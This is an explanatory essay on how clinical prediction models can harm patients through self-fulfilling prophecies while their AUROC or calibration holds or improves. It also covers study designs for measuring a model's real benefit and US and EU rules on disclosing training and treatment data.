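Hospitals usually adopt a risk model because it predicted well in validation studies, and they later judge it by whether it still does. But when doctors act on the predictions, they change who gets treated, which changes the outcomes used to check the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes the conditions under which a model can make patients worse off while its measured accuracy holds steady or improves.

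### A harmful model with a rising AUROC

The paper's main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

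In the invented figures below, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises survival by 15 percentage points for patients with fast-growing tumours and does not change it for the others.

| Six-month survival | Slow tumour | Fast tumour | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Only slow tumours treated | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |

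With a single yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is the average of the proportion of survivors who had slow tumours and the proportion of deceased patients who had fast ones. Both are 60% at first, giving an AUROC of 0.60. Under the new policy they are 71% and 65%, and the AUROC rises to 0.68. Deaths also rise, from 50% to 57.5% (75 more per 1,000 patients), but a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

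Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. Their proofs assume that:

- the model has one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same;
- doctors used to treat everyone or no one;
- doctors now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which includes one group and excludes the other.

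Under these assumptions, care changes for only one group. If everyone used to get treatment and the model predicts survival, the group with the worse prognosis stops getting it. If the treatment was helping them, their survival falls, the gap between the groups widens and the AUROC rises. The model is then both harmful and self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on the original data. In the paper's numerical experiments, harm occurred even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC.

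The same reasoning covers the other combinations:

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Doctors sometimes reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention ventilators during a pandemic, and scores for small cell lung cancer meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

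### What calibration before and after deployment means

The paper's second result is that if a model is well calibrated on the historical data and stays well calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then outcomes for patients with given features have not changed. Either doctors treat these patients as before, or the treatment they added or withdrew had no effect on the outcome.

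In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, which was correct under the old policy. Their survival is now 25%, so a calibration check would reveal the drop, which the AUROC did not. The check would not show the cause, because a sicker group of patients could produce the same gap between predicted and actual survival.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong if the treatment has side effects. Suppose the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have remained calibrated, and half the patients would have avoided a treatment that did not help them.

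The result is also weaker for models with many features. The proof, in a 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, relies on each feature value having a different prediction, but a real model often gives the same prediction to very different patients. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk for two equally large groups, and the new policy lowers the risk to 20% in one and raises it to 40% in the other. The model stays calibrated even though half of these patients are worse off. If the model is calibrated both before and after the policy change, and the mix of patients is the same, the overall rate of the outcome is still unchanged, so the model cannot have produced a net improvement in the outcome it predicts.

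### When falling accuracy is a sign of success

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack, half have a 10% risk, and none of them takes a preventive drug. The clinic introduces a model and treats everyone with a predicted risk above 25%. The drug halves the risk, so the high-risk group now has a 20% risk and the overall rate falls from 25% to 15%. Because the treatment works, the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the model now appears to overestimate risk twofold in the high-risk group.

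Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treating flagged patients affects a published hospital model's measured performance. They marked a share of the flagged but untreated patients as treated, then changed a share of the bad outcomes in that group to good ones. The measured AUROC fell as treatment followed alerts more often and worked better, although the model did not change.

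They also derived a correction. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients and 20 of those die, so only 10% of its alerts seem right. If the extra treatment prompted by the alerts prevented another 20 deaths, 40 of the flagged patients would have died without it, and the corrected figure is 20%. The correction worked well in simulations. But using it means estimating how many deaths the treatment prevented, which again requires records of every important reason for treatment. The method also assumes that doctors respond only to alerts, so patients without one get the same care as before.

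Treatment can also make the worse of two models look better, as in the simulation by Boyer and colleagues. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) show that this can happen when an intervention prevents the outcome. A model that gives high scores to the patients the intervention helps most is then at a disadvantage, because many of those patients no longer have the outcome. Comparing models on only the control group of a randomised trial avoids this bias but leaves out the treated patients. Their method includes the treated patients, reweighting their data to resemble what would have happened without treatment. In their experiments, it chose the better model more often than using the control group alone.

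A falling AUROC can also mean that a model is failing. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a study of a model that predicts death after surgery, reports a modestly lower AUROC than the original model had. Clinicians had acted on the predictions in some cases, which could have lowered the AUROC. But the original data included both inpatients and outpatients, while the new study covered only inpatients. Outpatients are usually at low risk and easy to rank, so leaving them out could also explain the fall.

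### Retraining on data the model has changed

When accuracy falls, developers often retrain the model on recent patients. In the heart attack example, the retrained model would predict risks of 20% and 10%. Nobody would be above the 25% threshold, so the clinic would stop giving the drug and the high-risk group would return to a 40% risk. The new model correctly estimates risk under current care, but that care depends on the old model's alerts. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) makes this point about any model fitted directly to such data.

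Retraining can also make a harmful policy look well supported. The cancer centre's retrained model would predict 25% survival for fast tumours. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.68, for as long as the centre withheld radiotherapy. By the calibration result, introducing this second model would change nothing, so the harm from withholding radiotherapy would continue.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment that oxygenates the blood. A model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only if predicted survival is at least 10%, so the patient does not get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts 0% survival for similar patients. If ECMO improves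 in the meantime, the hospital will not find out whether the treatment could now save them.

Retraining is still useful when the world changes for other reasons. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC over six years from 0.875 to 0.893. But the simulation used past records, so the predictions could not have affected anyone's care.

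One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom doctors do not see the score. Developers can retrain the model on these patients' data because its scores have not influenced their treatment. If the hospital chooses them at random, they also serve as a comparison group. At the cancer centre, 40% of held-out patients with fast tumours would survive, compared with 25% of other patients with fast tumours, so the harm would be obvious. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding scores becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which avoids withholding scores but leaves less data to learn from.

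The problem already affects models in use. Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors could see version 3 while developers were preparing to deploy version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors may have been responding to version 3, which was a practical difficulty in introducing version 4.

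### How far the results carry

The assumption that doctors used to treat everyone or no one is the least likely to hold in practice. Suppose a hospital has enough of a treatment for only half of its patients and allocates it by lottery. It then introduces a model and treats the half with the better prognosis. The table shows two invented versions of this hospital.

| | Treatment helps good-prognosis patients more | Treatment helps poor-prognosis patients more |
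|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis: survival without and with treatment | 50%, 70% | 60%, 65% |
| Poor prognosis: survival without and with treatment | 35%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Overall survival under the lottery | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| Overall survival using the model | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| AUROC before and after | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.73 |

The AUROC rises by similar amounts in both versions, but the model reduces deaths in one and increases them in the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies like this to future work. They advise against relying on their table of harm and benefit to evaluate new models, and offer it instead for reviewing models that hospitals introduced without a proper test.

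The central warning does not depend on these assumptions, because one counterexample is enough to show that a rising AUROC does not guarantee benefit. No one knows how often real models cause this kind of harm. The evidence is mostly theoretical, since van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data and the ECMO case is hypothetical. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on predictions that influence their own outcomes. It uses mortality models as an example, because a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

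Such cases are hard to document because nobody sees how the patients would have done with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when it does not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death looks the same as one that treatment could have prevented.

### Studies that measure benefit

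To find out whether a model helps patients, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without it. A comparison of outcomes before and after its introduction provides weak evidence, because staffing, treatments or the mix of patients may have changed at the same time. Three other designs provide stronger evidence.

| Design | What it needs | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of access to the model | Enough doctors, wards or hospitals to divide at random | During a staged introduction |
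| Regression discontinuity at the alert threshold | A strict alert rule and many patients with scores near it | Once alerts are live in a few wards |
| Bounds from existing data | Past outcomes and the correct diagnosis for each patient | Before anyone sees a score |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, receive the model, much as the Pittsburgh investigators proposed in 1997. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients is the effect of using the model in practice, which takes into account any alerts that doctors ignore. A hospital that cannot introduce a model everywhere at once can choose the first wards at random and compare them with the rest. The average result may not reveal harm to a small group, so the researchers should name groups of concern in advance, such as pneumonia patients with asthma.

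Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are costly and can take years, and by then the model may need updating. The trials also remain rare. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found only one trial of an early warning score that had randomised individual patients. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

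Gallo and colleagues instead used regression discontinuity, comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold at Stanford Hospital. The Epic Deterioration Index scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In four wards, a score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist. The main analysis used 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold.

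At the threshold, the alert reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). When the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the interval contained zero. They found no clear effect on deaths in hospital (an estimated reduction of 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise). As a check, they ran the same analysis on patients whose scores had been calculated silently and found no significant jump at the threshold.

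Staff decide whether to make an emergency call or transfer a patient. A meeting about a patient could make a later call unnecessary without making the patient any healthier, so the main result is weaker evidence of benefit than a fall in deaths would be.

The study also used each patient's highest score, which an earlier alert might have affected. Gallo and colleagues expected this to make the benefit look smaller, if it had any effect. Hait shows that it can instead make the benefit look larger if alerts raise later scores, for example because closer monitoring records worse vital signs. In one of Hait's examples, this exaggerates the benefit by about 0.4 percentage points. Hait's paper uses the study as motivation but does not reassess its results.

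Hait also proves that if alerts move later scores in only one direction, the number of patients on each side of the threshold limits the error. With 100 patients per point just below the threshold and 90 just above, the error can be at most 10/90, or 11 percentage points. This worst-case error is as large as the effect measured at Stanford. The Stanford team found no significant pile-up of patients at the threshold, but such a test can miss a real one.

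The standard method also assumes that the model stays the same. When developers update it using earlier patients' results, those patients' treatment affects later patients' scores. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact*, deal with this by calculating the score each patient would have had under different versions of the model and threshold, then comparing patients with similar sets of scores. In a simulated prevention programme whose threshold kept changing, they estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. To use this method, a hospital has to keep every version of its model and threshold.

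The estimate applies only near the threshold, so a study of a pneumonia model used to send low-risk patients home would not detect harm to asthma patients who scored far below the threshold.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier trial, or records from before any model was in use, to calculate the best and worst results a new model could have. With records alone, the method relies mainly on the assumptions that a correct alert never makes a patient's outcome worse, that a false alert never makes it better, and that doctors who get no alert act as if there were no model.

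Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients and wants to introduce a model that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays.

| What the new model would have done | Patients | Survived without the model | Possible survivors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Correct alert | 100 | 70 | 70 to 100 |
| False alert | 100 | 90 | 0 to 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 830 to 950 |

Survival with the model would therefore be between 83% and 95%, compared with 92% without it. The range is wide mainly because the method allows that every false alert could be fatal, and it widens as a model raises more alerts. In simulations based on bail decisions in US courts, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the range was 0.14 wide for a model that raised few alerts and 0.45 for one that raised many. Data from an earlier trial of a similar model can narrow the range. Trial data can also show that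 an assumption is false, for instance if patients did better when the model was wrong, but cannot prove it true.

The third assumption rules out false reassurance, such as a doctor sending an asthma patient home because no alert appeared. The method also requires a correct answer that the prediction cannot change. This holds for whether a patient has pneumonia but not for whether the patient will die, because treatment can affect that. Even a correct prognosis can still do harm. The cancer centre's model correctly predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would die sooner, and the centre harmed them by acting on that prediction.

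## What developers report and what reviewers and regulators require

Doctors and hospitals could avoid many of these mistakes if they knew how a model's developers had handled treatment. Reviews of published models show that developers often do not report this, or recommend their models for decisions that the analysis cannot support.

### How often published models account for treatment

*Treatment use in prognostic model research* (Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 articles on models that predict cardiovascular disease in the general population. The search ended in June 2013, so the results describe older practice. The review used a lenient criterion, counting an article as reporting treatment if it gave the use of one relevant treatment or discussed how treatment might have affected the results. Even so, 91 articles (30%) did neither. Reporting rose from 56% of the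 articles published up to 2008 to 83% of those published later.

Only three of the 302 articles reported changes in medication during follow-up, which typically lasted ten years, long enough for many people to start taking statins or blood pressure drugs. Of the 124 articles that developed a new model, 54 used treatment as a feature, 20 excluded treated patients, and none modelled changes in treatment during follow-up.

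These counts don't show how many of the models were misleading, because some uses require only the risk under current care. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the way developers handled treatment suits the use they recommend.

*The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) examined 33 papers on predicting the course of COVID-19, all available by early May 2020. In 21 of them (64%), the developers recommended their model for treatment decisions without a suitable analysis. Of these, twelve did not mention treatments given after the prediction, five mentioned them but did not account for them, and four counted treatment as part of the outcome. Another seven papers did not make clear what risk they estimated.

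Of the 33 papers, only five had an analysis that clearly matched their aim, and all five aimed to predict a combined outcome that included treatment, such as death or intensive care. None of the 33 estimated patients' risk without a treatment.

These papers date from the first months of a pandemic, so the proportions may not apply to models developed with more time. But the mismatch also occurs elsewhere. The ECMO models, for example, were meant to guide a treatment that all their training patients had received.

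### Four risks for the same patient

Prosepe and colleagues also measured how much a prediction changes depending on how treatment is handled. They used the records of 22,251 people in Dutch hospitals who tested positive for the virus in 2020. They estimated four different 28-day risks from the same features (age, sex, number of other medical conditions and wave of the pandemic). The table gives the results for a 75-year-old man with two other conditions in the second wave. The last two columns show the same four risks for the invented pneumonia hospital.

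| Predicted event | Dutch COVID-19 patient | Invented hospital, asthma | Invented hospital, no asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 46% | 96.5% | 20.8% |
| Death under current care | 40% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| Death if nobody went to intensive care | 39% | 30% | 12% |
| Death on the ward, before any move to intensive care | 33% | 1.5% | 10.8% |

The 39% is almost certainly too low, because if intensive care saves lives, the risk without it should be higher than the 40% under current care. Prosepe and colleagues attribute the low estimate to unmeasured confounding, since the data lacked breathing rate and blood oxygen, which affect both who goes to intensive care and who dies. They asked the right question for a decision about intensive care but could not answer it with their data. They meant the models only as illustrations and did not validate them.

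Counting intensive care as an outcome also changed the patients' risk ranking. People under 70 moved up and older people moved down, because younger patients were likely to go to intensive care but not to die. A hospital that used such a score to allocate intensive care beds would favour the kinds of patients who had received them before.

In the invented hospital, the combined outcome removes the asthma rule. Patients with asthma get by far the highest risk score, which is safer when the decision is whom to send home. But their score would be just as high if doctors had sent them to intensive care purely as a precaution. The Pittsburgh researchers partly avoided this problem in the PORT data by counting intensive care only for emergencies such as respiratory failure or shock. With that definition, however, a patient whose early treatment prevented respiratory failure counts as having done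 well, so the outcome again reflects the effect of treatment.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

Researchers who publish a prediction model can follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist. It covers the model's purpose, its intended users and its place in the patient's care. Researchers should also explain how they handled missing data and, if relevant, which treatments patients received and how the analysis dealt with them. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a set of questions that helps reviewers judge whether the data suited the model's purpose, whether the features would be available at the time of use, and whether the developers handled missing values properly.

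The 1997 pneumonia paper would have met much of this standard. Cooper and colleagues listed the features, described the patients, explained the ambiguous zeros and stated their assumption about home care. They could still have left out intensive care under the words "if relevant", since authors may not consider a treatment relevant when it is not in their data. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI could have objected that the model lacked patients treated at home and used measurements taken after admission. Either objection might have led the reviewer to ask about treatment, though not necessarily.

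An earlier review of the COVID-19 models used the original PROBAST and rated most of them at high risk of bias. Only the separate review by Prosepe's group established how many had handled treatment in a way that fitted their intended use.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argued in a letter responding to TRIPOD+AI that developers of decision-support models need to report which treatments the model targets and how they expect treatment decisions to change. *The risks of risk assessment* proposes adding the prediction estimand to both TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI.

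### A prediction estimand for the admission decision

The proposed estimand has five items. The table lists them for a model that would help doctors decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia, and compares them with what the MedisGroups models predicted.

| Item | Needed for the admission decision | MedisGroups models |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Adults with pneumonia whom a doctor could reasonably either admit or send home | Patients already in hospital |
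| Time of use | When the doctor decides on admission | Up to 48 hours after arrival, when the last values came in |
| Outcome and time horizon | Death from any cause within 30 days, in hospital or at home | Death before discharge or transfer |
| Features | Facts known before the decision, such as age, asthma and first blood pressure | 46 findings, including the most abnormal values from 48 hours |
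| Treatment options | Home with antibiotics, returning if worse; or admission, with intensive care if needed | Whatever care 78 hospitals gave, none of it recorded |

The last row would have exposed the missing treatment, because the developers would have had to state there that their predictions assume hospital care, including intensive care for some patients. A hospital could then have seen that a low score did not describe a patient's risk at home.

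Deciding which treatments belong in that row can be hard. Pajouheshnia and colleagues separate the treatments that a model is meant to guide from background treatments, which patients receive anyway. If a model helps choose patients for kidney transplants, the transplant is a guided treatment and dialysis is a background one. Developers should define the options for guided treatments exactly and describe the background treatments so that other hospitals can check whether theirs are similar. For pneumonia, a patient's usual asthma inhaler could count as background treatment, but intensive care could not, because a patient sent home loses quick access to it.

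Van Geloven's group also recommends reporting how patients entered the data, how doctors assigned treatment, and which assumptions and methods support the estimate. These details matter because developers can state one estimand and calculate another. For example, a developer could copy the middle column of the table into a paper but train the model on MedisGroups data. Those data could not provide the risk at home because they include no patients treated there.

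### What US law requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is one of two federal agencies with rules that could apply to a pneumonia score. It regulates medical devices, including some software, but a 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets several conditions. One condition is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. FDA guidance, which is not binding, recommends describing the underlying data and logic in plain language.

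If the pneumonia score had qualified for this exemption, its developer would not have had to tell the FDA about the missing treatment. Doctors could have seen the negative weight for asthma in a readable model, which would have helped them spot the problem but not its cause. If the score had counted as a device, FDA reviewers could have asked about intensive care, but disclosure would have depended on whether they thought to ask. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that many decision support tools built into medical records software fall outside FDA review.

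The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified medical records software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. The requirements listed in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) include the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their leaders and software developers to show them the source attributes.

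A year later, the agency changed its position. In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" these requirements, which it called the AI model card, in a rule titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final version, known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, so the old requirements still apply in early December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the final rule removes the duties to provide source attributes, to let users access and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools.

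Even those requirements would probably not have forced a vendor to disclose the missing treatment data. A hospital should have learned from the description of the training data that all the patients were inpatients, which might have prompted it to ask how they were treated. But the categories Nonalgorithmic lists do not include how doctors treated the training patients. The vendor would have had to mention intensive care under known risks and limits only if it had already recognised the problem.

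After 28 December, a vendor may still have duties under customer contracts, any applicable FDA rules, and nondiscrimination law. Nondiscrimination law covers unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. It could apply to the asthma rule if a patient's asthma counted as a disability, but it does not directly require a vendor to report missing treatments.

### What the EU AI Act will require

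The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing the fault directly. Developers of high-risk systems will have to state their assumptions about what their data represent, assess whether the data suit the intended purpose, and identify data gaps that would prevent compliance with the Act. Medical software counts as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment under EU device law, as a model that guides admission probably would.

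The lack of intensive care records is arguably such a gap, so the developer of a pneumonia model should have to find and address it. The full analysis would go to the authorities in technical documentation, while hospitals would get instructions for use, which must describe known risks and, where appropriate, the training data. A hospital might therefore learn about the missing treatment records, but only if the developer had understood why they mattered.

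The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. As of December 2026, developers of such devices do not yet have to comply under either timetable.

### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

ONC justified the removal partly by saying that few people used the information. According to the National Law Review, developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with it. These reports are plausible, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read about training data before acting on a score. But they came from the companies that had to pay for compliance, and the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to drop it. ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

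Nonalgorithmic reports an official estimate that the rule will save $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so it does not show how much the source attributes cost. Hospitals may not see much of the money. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will invest the savings in innovation rather than directly cut prices.

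Most public comments on the source attributes opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, rather than doctors at the bedside. These teams can use a model's description to reject it before anyone sees a score, and later to check whether it performs as the vendor promised. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, as reported in TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

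Other commenters warned that dropping certification requirements moves work from developers to hospitals, which now have to verify what the software does and negotiate for any functions they want to keep. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for the removed functions, and that separate charges would make prices clearer. This reply is more convincing for optional software features than for facts about training data, because a hospital usually has no other way to find out how patients were selected or treated if the vendor does not disclose it.

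Vendors can also cite trade secrecy, which is a serious objection to publishing a model's code or weights but a weak one to stating the treatment conditions. For the pneumonia model, a vendor could write: "Predicts death in hospital under usual inpatient care, which may include intensive care. Treatment was not recorded." A competitor would learn almost nothing from this. Describing the actual treatment policy would take more work, because someone would have to find out how the hospitals in the training data had treated their patients. If that is no longer possible, the vendor would have to say so.

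Nonalgorithmic recommends that, without a federal requirement, hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. Hospitals could also add the five items of the prediction estimand. A large health system can probably insist on these terms, but a small hospital that depends on one records vendor has less bargaining power.

A contract also does not show whether the vendor's description is accurate. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve care in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These figures are public because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit. To check a pneumonia model, a hospital would need a similar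 record of each score, the doctor's decision, the treatment that followed and whether the patient was alive 30 days later.
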